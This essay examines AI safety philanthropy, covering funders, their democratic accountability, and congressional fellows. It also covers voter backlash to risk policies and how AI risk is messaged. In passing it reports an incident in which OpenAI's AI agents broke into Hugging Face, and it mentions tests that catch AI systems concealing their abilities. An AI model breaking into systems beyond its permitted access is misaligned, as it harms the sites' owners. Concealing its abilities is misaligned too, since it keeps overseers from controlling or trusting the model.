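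### What is still neglected?

In a forum discussion, *What would it look like for AIS to no longer be neglected? (2023)*, one participant suggested that AI safety would have to resemble the global campaigns against climate change or the American military-industrial complex. By that standard, it is still neglected. But with logarithmic returns, the value of additional work falls gradually, without a cut-off at which the field stops being neglected. An average for the whole field also doesn't show the large differences in neglect within it.

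Coefficient Giving, the biggest funder, says that it is now limited mainly by staff time rather than money, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. A capable person may therefore add more than another donor would. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* calls recruiting and training badly neglected, because people with the right skills prefer research or policy. That claim is more convincing for people than for money, since BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers, has raised $71 million.

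Small applicants still run short of money. Manifund reports that when the new platform grantmaking.ai gave away $1 million in 2026, it received 581 applications, reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 projects were funded. At least 58 endorsed proposals got nothing from that round. At the average grant of about $30,000, funding all the endorsed proposals would have cost less than $2 million more.

AI companies probably leave other gaps, because they have commercial reasons to make their systems follow instructions but much weaker reasons to pay outsiders who might find that a product is too dangerous to sell. American law also restricts how much private foundations can spend on political advocacy. Coefficient Giving still describes some critical safety problems as ones "that no one owns" and is looking for founders to work on them.

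Some of these budgets are small. A fund for research on corrigibility, which means getting an AI system to accept correction or shutdown, planned to award at least $200,000 in 2026, and its first round gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. Many of the rejected applications may have been poor, and other organizations and the AI companies also work on shutdown. Still, the public already supports an off switch for the most powerful AI systems, but the researchers lack money and colleagues.

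## May private funders put AI risk above what the public ranks first?

Private funders may put AI risk above the economy or healthcare, because choosing an unpopular cause doesn't give them power over anyone, though the way they support it might. The public can ignore foundation-funded research into whether AI systems deceive their users. But if the same foundation pays the salary of a senator's adviser, it influences an office that belongs to the voters, so the foundation owes them an explanation.

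### How the largest funder chooses

The main donors to Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025) are Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, a married couple whose fortune comes from Facebook. According to its *Cause Selection*, the staff keep a long list of possible causes and briefly look into promising ones by reading and talking to a few experts. They investigate the best candidates more thoroughly, sometimes making small grants to find out what there is to fund. Before entering a field, they look for a specialist to run the program, and they may stay out if they can't find one.

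They judge causes by the familiar three factors of importance, tractability and neglectedness, and the public's ranking isn't a criterion.

AI's share of the money has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts total giving in 2025 at over $1 billion. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reported in September that the organization was on track to give $2 billion that year.

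| Year | Total giving | Committed to AI safety | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Over $1 billion | $351 million | About a third |
| 2026 (expected) | $2 billion | Over $1 billion | About half |

Total giving rose by more than half in 2025, so AI's share in 2024 was probably about a quarter. These shares are rough because the AI figures count commitments that grantees may spend over several years and may leave out some policy grants. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that global health has received the largest share of the couple's giving to date.

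Coefficient Giving has also made it easier for its staff to approve grants, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute to interest top mathematicians in AI safety. That speed is valuable if the danger is close, but few public agencies could spend $10 million with so little outside scrutiny.

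### Money from AI companies

Most other large funders give much less. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which plans to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million in 2025 and may direct several times as much in 2026.

The AI companies' own wealth could soon exceed all of this. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion in March 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The foundation gave away only about $7.6 million in 2024 but has pledged $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", which includes making AI models safer. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the resilience program.

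Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, which would come to about $38 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient, Transformer's main funder, thinks AI fortunes could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes if two AI companies go public and donors spend 10% of about $400 billion each year. Wealthy people have usually given about 1% to 1.5% a year, which would yield $4 billion to $6 billion.

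With this money, independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth, as Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient finances, to help analyze the break-in. Redwood's past grants came mostly from a Facebook fortune, but an evaluator that hopes for donations from Anthropic's staff has a reason to go easy on Anthropic.

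Critics also expect donors who work in AI to favor groups that reduce risk without slowing their companies down. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has publicly claimed that Coefficient refused to fund her organization because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. A refusal is weak evidence of that, since Coefficient turns down many proposals. But Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. In early 2025, he and Tuna moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest. The stake was worth an estimated $500 million that November.

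Coefficient has since promised future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to a malaria charity, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). So the couple don't stand to profit personally, but causes they care about still gain when AI companies do well.

### Three democratic objections

In *Just Giving* (2018), the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich describes large-scale philanthropy as an exercise of power that the public helps pay for. Suppose a donor owns $1 million of shares that cost her almost nothing. If she sold them, she would owe about $238,000 in federal tax and keep $762,000. If she gives them to a charity, she owes no tax on the gain, and deducting the gift from a large enough income can save her up to another $350,000. The gift then costs her about $412,000 and the Treasury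 about $588,000. Someone who doesn't earn enough to itemize deductions gets little or no tax benefit from donating.

Tax relief on donations is a public subsidy, so the public is entitled to set conditions on it. The subsidy is a weaker reason to let the public choose the causes, because it also helps churches and opera houses that hardly any voter would rank first. If the relief were withdrawn, donors could still spend the rest of their money on AI.

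The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings is more concerned with how giving changes relations between citizens. In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), she argues that people should judge philanthropy by its political consequences as well as its benefits. Rich donors can gain outsize influence over public life and can be paternalistic, treating the people they help as poor judges of their own interests. When Mark Zuckerberg gave $100 million to the schools of Newark, New Jersey, in 2010, he and a few politicians settled much of the plan before most parents had heard of it. Parents could reasonably have resented being left out, even if the schools improved.

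Work on AI catastrophe is usually less paternalistic toward the public, since a foundation that studies how to control AI systems isn't telling anyone how to live. The charge of paternalism better fits how a funder treats its grantees. A research group with only one likely funder can't easily refuse that funder's suggestions. Berger's letter warns that strategic funders can come to treat grantees almost as subcontractors.

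In *The Tyranny of Generosity* (2022), the philosopher Theodore Lechterman worries that private generosity can take over decisions that citizens should make together. Accident investigation is one example. After an airliner crashes in the United States, a public agency investigates, but after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI chose its own outside investigators. Redwood's work was useful, and it would be silly to refuse it because a foundation helped pay for it. But if foundations keep funding investigators, legislators may feel less pressure to create an agency that a company can't choose or dismiss.

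These objections don't imply that donors should follow opinion polls. A foundation that divided its grants exactly according to Gallup's ranking would still have an unelected board, receive the same tax relief, and have grantees who were just as dependent on it.

### The case for letting funders differ

Reich himself defends foundations on two grounds. In a 2013 essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* (2013), he argues that they can weaken "government orthodoxy" by letting more people define and provide public goods. He calls this the pluralism argument. His discovery argument is that foundations can take risks over longer periods than companies or elected officials. In *Just Giving*, he puts more weight on discovery, because the pluralism that foundations add mostly reflects the views of the rich.

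*What should we do about all this AI money?*, in the magazine Asterisk, records a July 2026 debate between Reich and Berger. (Coefficient helps fund Asterisk.) Reich said that philanthropists should pay for long experiments and then "audition" the successful ones for public legitimacy, usually by giving a legislature the evidence and asking it to expand them.

AI safety fits this model fairly well. Open Philanthropy began funding the field in 2015, when few voters or companies cared about it, and several governments have since set up AI safety institutes. But the model requires a result that legislators can examine. Researchers can show them that a test catches an AI system concealing its abilities, but not that a grant prevented an extinction. Reich also complained that bets on events 300 years away involve a lot of guesswork. A funder committing over $1 billion a year after a decade in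 the field is also no longer only experimenting.

Berger defends philanthropy on more individualist grounds. He considers a billionaire's giving broadly similar in kind to that of someone who donates a few hundred dollars, since both are acting on their own ideas of a good world. He thinks requiring a public justification for every gift would leave too little room for personal freedom. Reich replied with a story about Bill Gates, who watched a documentary while using an exercise machine and decided to try its curriculum in American schools. Reich said he also has ideas about education while exercising, but doesn't have Gates's money to act on them.

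Berger is more persuasive about choosing a cause, and Reich about how donors pursue it. If a nurse can give $50 to prevent AI catastrophe without asking her neighbors, it is hard to see why Moskovitz should need permission to give to the same cause. The Gates example is troubling because the money changed what happened in public schools, and it would be just as troubling even if the public ranked education first.

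Berger also argues that philanthropy should support "non-majoritarian" causes, which have a strong ethical case but no majority or market behind them. His best examples are causes that help people who can't vote in American elections, such as children who need a malaria vaccine. Preventing an AI catastrophe fits the argument less well, because the catastrophe would kill American voters too.

A private funder that copied the public's ranking would also mostly duplicate government spending. The federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, so everything Coefficient expects to give in 2026 would cover about two and a half hours of federal spending. Donors' expected spending on AI safety in 2026 equals about 0.3% of the $617.2 billion that Fortune (2026) reports Americans gave to charity in 2025. Because so much money goes elsewhere, a few donors can put AI first without making it society's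 first priority.

That argument for variety is weaker inside the field, where Coefficient provides more than half the private money. If its staff dismiss an approach, researchers have few other places to apply. New donors would help, but not much if most had worked at the same two companies.

### Research and training

Technical research is the easiest use of the money to defend, because other scientists can check the results and a government can decline to use them. Privately funded research groups may still weaken public bodies by hiring their staff. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, supports a new organization called Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving, who had been chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute. Irving might have left anyway, but Berger says that government institutes already struggle to keep staff, and he expects Coefficient to help AI safety groups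 pay more competitively.

Paying to train researchers has slower and wider effects. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to what became MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers. The first group under that name had five fellows, and MATS now takes around 100 at a time. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, some of them at AI companies and government institutes. So an agency that hires the best-qualified applicants may end up with advisers who learned the subject from one funder's grantees, even if nobody planned it. The funder can reduce this danger by also paying for training in rival approaches, including those of people who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe.

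### Who pays the senator's adviser?

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had helped launch with nearly $3 million in 2022. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing companies that build advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

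Critics objected to both the priorities being promoted and the funding of fellows. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on extinction would draw attention away from present harms such as bias and loss of privacy, and that licensing would entrench the biggest companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure and compared the program to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy advisers through a seemingly independent foundation.

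Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, answered that the program had no particular policy goals and didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or direct them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said his organization had no active role in selecting or placing fellows. He also denied that profit motivated the organization, and argued that rules on the most powerful systems would burden large companies most. The Senate offices that commented said that senators made their own decisions, that their fellow was supervised, or that their fellow did little AI work.

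The funders' answers were incomplete. Open Philanthropy wrote in a 2022 document that the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also said it valued ideological diversity. Levine wouldn't say how much the organization had spent on fellows since the first grant, and Zwetsloot didn't say how much of Horizon's budget still came from Open Philanthropy. But the critics didn't show that any fellow had changed a bill on a funder's behalf.

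Fellows can shift an office's priorities without anyone acting in bad faith. A senator has a limited staff budget and must normally give up an adviser on healthcare or prices to hire one on AI. A fellow paid by someone else costs the office almost nothing, so the senator can take up AI without giving up anything voters rank higher. Their influence can also last. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends donating to the program, says that everyone who had completed the fellowship stayed in policy or public service. Supporters see that as a success, but a critic could cite it as a reason for concern.

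Refusing all such help would leave Congress more dependent on company lobbyists. Boston Review's *Policy Advocates*, a reply to Reich, similarly argues that foundation-funded advocacy may increase pluralism while corporate lobbying is so powerful. Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment until 1995, when Congress stopped funding the office. Zwetsloot said that ideally government offices would employ enough permanent experts to make programs like his unnecessary.

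### Election spending

American charities may not support candidates, and donors can't deduct campaign contributions. Reich classes partisan spending as political giving, which is legal but different from philanthropy. His discovery argument doesn't cover such spending, because helping to choose legislators is very different from asking them to adopt a successful experiment. The groups for and against stricter AI rules each spent more than $50 million on the 2026 midterms, which gave them influence that almost no individual voter could match.

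Voters at least get the final decision. If a donor pays for advertisements explaining why AI is dangerous, she is openly trying to change the public's ranking, and voters can reject her argument. It is worse if she pays for advertisements about crime to defeat an opponent of AI rules, because she may then get the AI policy she wants from an election in which AI never came up.

### What would make funders more accountable?

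Disclosure is the easiest remedy and suits the dispute over fellows best. Congressional offices could publish who pays each fellow, how much, and what positions the funder has taken on bills the fellow works on. Stretton's rule would go further, but it would stop many AI fellows from working on AI, the subject offices want them for. Public money for the same positions would solve that problem. Disclosure does little about unequal power, since voters who know about a billionaire's influence still have less influence themselves.

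Limiting tax relief would reduce what the public contributes to donors' priorities. Berger agrees that the rules favor the rich, but he thinks the tax treatment of shares that have risen in value matters more than donor-advised funds, which are accounts that give donors an immediate deduction but let them wait years before passing the money to a working charity. Reich calls the funds a scandal and wants donors who use them to commit to paying out perhaps 10% or 20% a year. Faster payouts would make the subsidy more useful, but would also give AI donors more influence sooner, while governments are still writing the main AI laws. Donors can also give up tax relief and work through an ordinary company, which has to disclose less.

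Participatory grantmaking gives people affected by a funder's work a vote on some of its grants. It suits neighborhood programs better than efforts to prevent AI catastrophe, because a catastrophe would affect everyone and most participants would struggle to judge a proposal for inspecting a neural network. They could still judge whether a foundation should pay for political advocacy, or how much of its AI budget should address harms that are already happening. The OpenAI Foundation has moved slightly in this direction with a commission that advises on its giving and includes the labor activist Dolores Huerta, but the board makes the final decisions.

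Outside reviewers could examine a funder's largest grants and publish their criticisms along with its replies. Independent reviewers are hard to find because many people who know enough about AI safety have received Coefficient's money or hope to. Skeptical superforecasters and critics such as Raji would be better choices than another panel of grantees. Reviewing a sample of grants a year or two after approval would avoid delaying urgent work, and new donors could read the results before deciding whether to trust the funder with their money.

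## What happens when risk policy runs ahead of public priorities?

A government can act on a danger that voters rank low without provoking them. Voters tend to rebel when a policy places a noticeable burden on them, especially if they distrust the people who imposed it. They mostly ignore a policy that doesn't, and a later government can cut it just as quietly. A threat ranking predicts either outcome poorly because it doesn't show who would bear the burden of a policy.

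### How a backlash starts

Suppose a climate law makes a woman spend €20,000 on a new heating system. She has to pay now, while the benefit is a slightly smaller chance of floods and droughts decades from now. Even if the law works, nobody will be able to name a person it saved. She may still accept the cost if she thinks the government shares it out fairly. But if she thinks ministers are lecturing her while they spare the rich, she will resent the law, and neighbors who don't have to pay anything can come to resent it too.

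The French government planned to raise fuel taxes in January 2019 by 6.5 cents a liter for diesel and 2.9 cents for gasoline. A year earlier, it had replaced its tax on large fortunes with a much narrower one. On November 17, 2018, more than 280,000 people, many in the yellow safety vests that French drivers must carry, blocked roads across the country. In polls that month, more than two thirds of French people supported the protesters, and in December the government canceled the increase.

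Returning the money to the public might not have helped. Shortly after the protests, Douenne and Fabre (2022), in *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion*, asked a representative sample about a carbon tax whose revenue would be split equally among all adults. It would have left 70% of households better off, but only 10% of respondents supported it, according to Douenne. Most people thought they would lose money, and many wrongly believed that the poor would lose most. Changing those beliefs could raise support a good deal, but information changed them only slightly because opponents tended to discount good news about the tax. People were angry when surveyed, so 10% may be unusually low. Still, the government had already abandoned its long-term plan to keep raising the carbon tax, as Douenne and Fabre note.

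### The German heating law

In February 2023, the German press obtained a draft law requiring any heating system installed from January 2024 to use at least 65% renewable energy. About three quarters of households heated with gas or oil, so for most owners the next boiler would have to be a heat pump or something similar. *The Electoral Impact of Housing Climate Policy* (Kistinger, Kögel and colleagues, 2026) estimates that switching an average house cost €20,000 to €53,000, based on reports from 110 households. An efficient heat pump might save about €9,750 in running costs over 20 years, so the net cost to owners depended heavily on subsidies. Parliament passed a milder law on September 8, but the government didn't publish the new subsidies until December 29, so people argued about the cost for ten months without knowing how much of it they would have to pay.

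Kistinger and colleagues used census data on buildings to estimate how many residents of each municipality faced high costs. They compared the October 2023 state elections in Bavaria and Hesse with Lower Saxony's, held a year earlier, before the leak. In the most affected municipalities, relative to less affected ones, the conservative opposition gained 6.5 percentage points, the far right gained 2.4, and the parties in the federal government lost 2.9. High gas prices also hit old houses hard, and the comparison removes the effect of those prices only if it was about the same in both years.

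People who had little to pay also became angry. In *Not in My Basement*, Bechtel, Blossey and Michel (2026) surveyed 2,377 Germans in the winter of 2024 to 2025, partly through chatbot interviews. A third owned homes with fossil-fuel heating, but 46% described some economic effect on their household. On those figures, almost six in ten of those who felt affected were renters or owned homes with cleaner heating. Some may have been right, since landlords can pass on costs. But a third of those who felt affected complained about rising heating costs, which the researchers think they partly confused with the earlier jump in energy prices.

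Party loyalty mattered too. Among supporters of the far-right AfD, 37% owned homes with fossil-fuel heating, but 60% felt affected by the bill. The National (2023) reported that the party's leader, Alice Weidel, compared the bill to a "new vaccine mandate", a comparison that makes sense only as a complaint about government orders. Bechtel and colleagues found that even the most favorable redesign they tested wouldn't win a majority. The conservatives campaigned on repeal in the 2025 election, won, and have begun to undo the law's main provisions.

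### A vaccine for a pandemic that never came

The American swine flu program of 1976 began after tests in February at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, found a virus resembling the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. It had spread to more than 200 recruits. Officials had little time to act, according to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), because vaccine makers grew the virus in fertilized eggs and were about to slaughter their roosters, which would have stopped production for months. According to an official memo, the government could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". One adviser wanted to stockpile the vaccine without giving it to anyone yet, but the others preferred to vaccinate the whole country.

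At first, about half of Americans said they intended to get the shot, according to CBS News' *Intent to Get Flu Vaccine Doesn't Match Reality*. Then the manufacturers refused to release the vaccine unless the government covered claims for injuries, which made it sound unsafe. Soon after vaccinations began, three elderly people who had gotten their shots at the same clinic died. Investigators found no link to the vaccine, but the press coverage was frantic. When cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome appeared among vaccinated people, officials stopped the program on December 16, after about ten weeks.

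Sencer and Millar argue that if swine flu had spread, the vaccine's protection would have far outweighed the small risk of paralysis. Sencer directed the Center for Disease Control during the program and lost his job afterwards, so he has an interest in defending it, but the argument is sound. Since no pandemic came, people saw the harm with no benefit to weigh against it. Many also suspected President Ford of political motives in an election year, although GAO later found that the decision rested mainly on scientific evidence. Public health officials lost credibility, according to *Swine flu of 1976* (2009), an interview with Harvey Fineberg, who had studied the program. Fineberg told WNYC Studios that officials in this position face blame whether they act or not.

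### Stockholm learns to like a toll

Stockholm's congestion charge had an equally bad start. In 2002, the city's Social Democratic mayor promised not to introduce road tolls. Her party then agreed to a trial because the Greens demanded one in return for supporting the national government. Of the newspaper articles about the charge, 39% were negative and 3% were positive. Opponents called for a referendum, expecting to win, but the vote came only after the trial.

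From January 3 to July 31, 2006, Stockholm charged drivers €1 to €2 each time they entered or left the inner city, up to €6 a day, according to *The Stockholm congestion charges*. Traffic across the boundary fell by about 22%. In September, 53% voted to keep the charge. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) tracks support for the charge through a series of surveys, excluding people who answered "don't know".

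| Year | Support | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 43% | Trial planned |
| 2005 | 34% | Just before the trial |
| 2006 | 53% | Four months into the trial |
| 2007 | 65% | Just after the charge became permanent |
| 2011 | 68% | Charge well established |

Eliasson found that only a small part of the rise in support came from people changing their minds when they saw the roads clear, which is the usual explanation. Support grew by 12 points between 2006 and 2007 while beliefs about the charge's effects stayed the same. Even among people who thought the charge did nothing for congestion, support more than tripled from its lowest point. Among drivers who paid often, support rose from 15% to 53%. One possible reason is that people resist change, so once the charge existed, they resisted abolishing it. Another is that the problems they had feared, such as overcrowded trains, didn't appear.

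The charge survived, but the party that introduced it lost power in the 2006 election, both nationally and in Stockholm. The new governments had promised to respect the referendum, and they also wanted the revenue for a new bypass. In Edinburgh, people voted on a charge before trying one and rejected it by a clear majority, according to *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging* by Transport & Environment, which campaigns for cleaner transport. *Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* reports that Swedish support slipped a little after the charges were revised.

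Smoking bans have a similar history. Ireland banned smoking in pubs, restaurants and most other workplaces in March 2004. Geoffrey Fong and colleagues surveyed Irish smokers, the people the ban restricted, before and after it took effect, and found that their support for a total ban in pubs rose from 13% to 46%.

### Why did some policies survive?

Public concern about congestion doesn't explain the difference. A study of Stockholm, Helsinki and Lyon that Eliasson cites found that 65% to 80% of residents considered congestion one of the most important urban problems, but those who worried about it were no more likely to support congestion charges. Initial popularity and trust don't explain the difference either, because only a third of Stockholmers supported the charge just before it began, and introducing it broke a promise.

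The size of the burden seems more important. A Stockholm driver paid at most €6 a day and could avoid that by taking the train. An Irish smoker lost a few minutes. A German homeowner faced a bill larger than many people's savings. French drivers faced only a few extra cents a liter, but many lived where they had no other way to get to work.

Timing also mattered. Stockholmers voted on a charge they had already paid, while Bavarians and Hessians voted on a heating rule that hadn't yet taken effect. But experience with a policy isn't always enough to win support for it. The French had been paying a carbon tax since 2014, and each increase gave them a new reason to object. Stockholm's charge stayed much the same for years, so people could get used to it.

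This evidence comes from a handful of cases, and governments that expected the worst reactions probably never tried such policies. The swine flu program also fits the pattern only partly. The vaccine was voluntary, and support collapsed because the danger didn't appear.

### Why prevention wins no votes

A policy can also fail because politicians get no credit for it. Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) found that American voters reward the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness, although a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage.

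They compared federal spending with presidential votes in the counties of every state except Alaska at five elections from 1988 to 2004. They controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national swings, so a county that always votes Republican or always floods wouldn't distort the result. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning, had no detectable effect. Federal spending followed the same pattern, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

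Healy and Malhotra compared preparedness spending over two election cycles with the damage in the next one. An extra 1% of spending, about $6.7 million, lowered damage by 0.105%, or about $49.4 million, a return of $7.37 per dollar. Because flood defenses keep working after the next election, Healy and Malhotra also added the savings from later cycles, reduced by 4% a year for interest and 6% for wear. This raised the estimated return to about $15 per dollar.

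The estimate is rough. Within its margin of error, each dollar could save from under $2 to about $13 in one cycle. The estimate is also an average, so the next project would return less if the government had already chosen the best ones.

Preparedness projects won no votes even when they began and ended within one presidential term, so shortsightedness may not explain why voters don't reward them. Relief won votes only when it was paid directly to individuals, and money for clearing a town's debris won none. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* argues that legislators underestimate how much voters value prevention. Voters could value prevention and still not reward it if they want flood defenses but never learn who paid for them.

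Voters didn't noticeably punish preparedness either. A modest AI oversight program funded from general taxes is therefore more likely to lose its budget because voters are indifferent to it than because they protest against it.

### Who would pay for AI rules?

Whether an AI policy would survive depends largely on who loses something when it takes effect. The table compares four kinds of measure, including a halt to frontier development, which means building no systems more capable than today's best.

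| Measure | Who pays first | What an ordinary user would notice | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of AI developers and incident reporting | A few large companies | Almost nothing | Disaster preparedness |
| Limits on the computing power used to train AI systems | AI companies, chipmakers and investors | Slower improvement, perhaps higher prices | Preparedness, or the fuel tax if prices rise |
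| Restrictions on products people use | Users | A familiar tool gets worse or disappears | German heating law |
| A halt to frontier development | AI companies, their investors and staff | Little at first | Swine flu vaccination |

Audits and incident reporting are the least likely to cause a popular backlash, because households don't pay for them directly. The companies that do pay could still lobby quietly for weaker rules, or blame the regulator to their customers when prices rise. A limit on computing power would also let people keep the products they already have. If it made those products more expensive, users would notice every month, as French drivers noticed the price of fuel. But most could switch to a cheaper chatbot more easily than a commuter could give up a car.

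Restrictions on products are much riskier. Suppose a regulator withdraws an AI system that 50 million people use because testers think it could help someone make a biological weapon. Users lose the system immediately, while any attack the withdrawal prevents is invisible. People who never used it may also object if they dislike the government telling others what software to run. A ban on apps that make fake nude pictures of real people would probably be better received because, as with a smoking ban, the victims can describe the harm and the users lose little that others sympathize with.

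A halt to AI development might be easier to begin than a product ban, since people usually mind losing something more than never having had it. But the harm to pensions and medical research would grow every year, whereas Stockholm's drivers got used to a congestion charge that barely changed. If another country carried on, people could also see exactly what they were missing.

If early action on AI risk worked, it would look unnecessary, and every quiet month would seem to confirm that the specialists had exaggerated, as happened in 1976 when the expected flu pandemic never came. One response is to prepare now and act later, like the adviser who wanted to stockpile the vaccine. A government could pass a law allowing it to halt AI development, agree on what would trigger a halt and rehearse one, while leaving developers alone for now. That would cost little and annoy few people. But the other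 advisers feared that the flu would spread faster than anyone could vaccinate against it, and a government that waits for unmistakable signs of danger from AI could also act too late.

### When policy lags behind the public

In 2026, much of AI policy may be behind public opinion. Since 64% of Americans say that AI is developing too fast, a government that required audits would hardly be imposing a concern that the public doesn't share. The votes against data centers also suggest that some people are tired of waiting for Congress and are using the powers their towns already have.

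Delay can also cause a backlash. If an AI system does serious, visible harm before any rules exist, politicians will have an incentive to do something quickly that voters can see, as they do after a hurricane. A ban on a popular product is easier to announce on television than a system of audits, but more likely to anger people once the shock wears off.

But people who want slower AI development haven't necessarily agreed to give anything up for it. As Bechtel and colleagues point out, most people in richer countries think climate change is important, yet governments there face growing opposition to the policies meant to limit it. A minister who withdrew a useful AI product because of the 64% could repeat the mistake made with the heating law.

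Politicians can also fear a backlash that wouldn't come. Opponents of Stockholm's congestion charge were so confident of public anger that they asked for the referendum themselves. A member of Congress who votes against AI audits because AI ranks eleventh among voters' concerns may overestimate how many voters would object to a cost that falls on a few large companies.

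## Does tying AI catastrophe to jobs or children work, and is it honest?

AI risk specialists probably win a bigger audience by talking about jobs or children than by talking about extinction. But no experiment has shown that this gets people to act, or to support laws to prevent loss of control of AI. Whether this approach is honest depends on what the audience comes to believe. A specialist who really worries about children can talk about them at length without deceiving anyone. She deceives people if she tells them a law will protect their jobs when she knows it won't, or if she denies having another reason for wanting it.

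Some specialists like the idea of tying AI catastrophe to jobs or children because few people base their vote on AI, and most of those who do seem to be thinking of something other than extinction.

### The Seismic message test

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence for reframing. The Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to take AI risk seriously, wrote it with the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. On October 20 and 21, 2025, the three organizations asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact their representative. The organizations wrote 18 messages of similar length, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk.

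Their method, maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages, so they can't call all of them compelling, as they could if they rated each one separately. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. An average respondent therefore saw each message about three times, and the whole sample saw it about 3,500 times. A simple way to score a message is to subtract how often people pick it as least compelling from how often they pick it as most compelling. For example, a message picked as most compelling 35% of the time and least compelling 15% of the time scores +20.

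Of the six themes, jobs scored highest. Children also did very well, and the three messages about children got similar scores, so the exact wording mattered little. Weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. People were more likely to pick inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk came last overall. The abstract says it came last "across all demographics", but it was worst or second-worst for most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

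One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the mental health theme's average, which would otherwise have been about zero. Each theme had only three messages, so a single bad one can lower the average a lot, and the existential risk messages may have included one too.

The score for messages about weapons of mass destruction also complicates the paper's conclusion. An AI-designed plague could kill a large share of humanity, so some of those messages were arguably about catastrophe too. The weapons messages did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Perhaps people don't mind hearing about catastrophe if they can picture the weapon.

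### What the test can't show

The scores only measure how the messages did against each other. If each of the 18 messages would persuade between 30% and 35% of people to sign a petition, one would still come last, but a campaign that used it would lose very little. The researchers also didn't compare respondents with people who saw no messages, so they can't tell whether any message changed anyone's mind, let alone for how long.

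Which worry ranks highest also depends on which ones a survey includes. Clearer Thinking, which studies how people reason, asked people to rate 16 worries about AI. The top three were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, none of which were among Seismic's six themes.

People can also find a message compelling without acting on it. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The survey didn't measure whether a message about jobs increased support for laws to keep AI under human control, which is what most specialists want.

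Trippenbach and colleagues are advocates who write that people like them were "moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger". Their result is more believable because it counts against the message that moved them. But organizations that run campaigns have an interest in finding that the right campaign would work.

The paper gives three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The paper acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence for these reasons in the case of AI. Nuclear war is a hard case for the first reason, because people dread it and *The Day After*, a 1983 film about it, moved public opinion. The paper's reply is that Hiroshima and the Second World War had made that danger concrete. If so, warnings of AI catastrophe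 may fail because it has no precedent rather than because they are about death.

### Do extinction warnings backfire?

Many critics have the opposite worry, that talk of extinction draws too much attention. In an editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If attention to extinction takes attention away from present harms, specialists who campaign on extinction do harm even when they succeed in raising concern about it.

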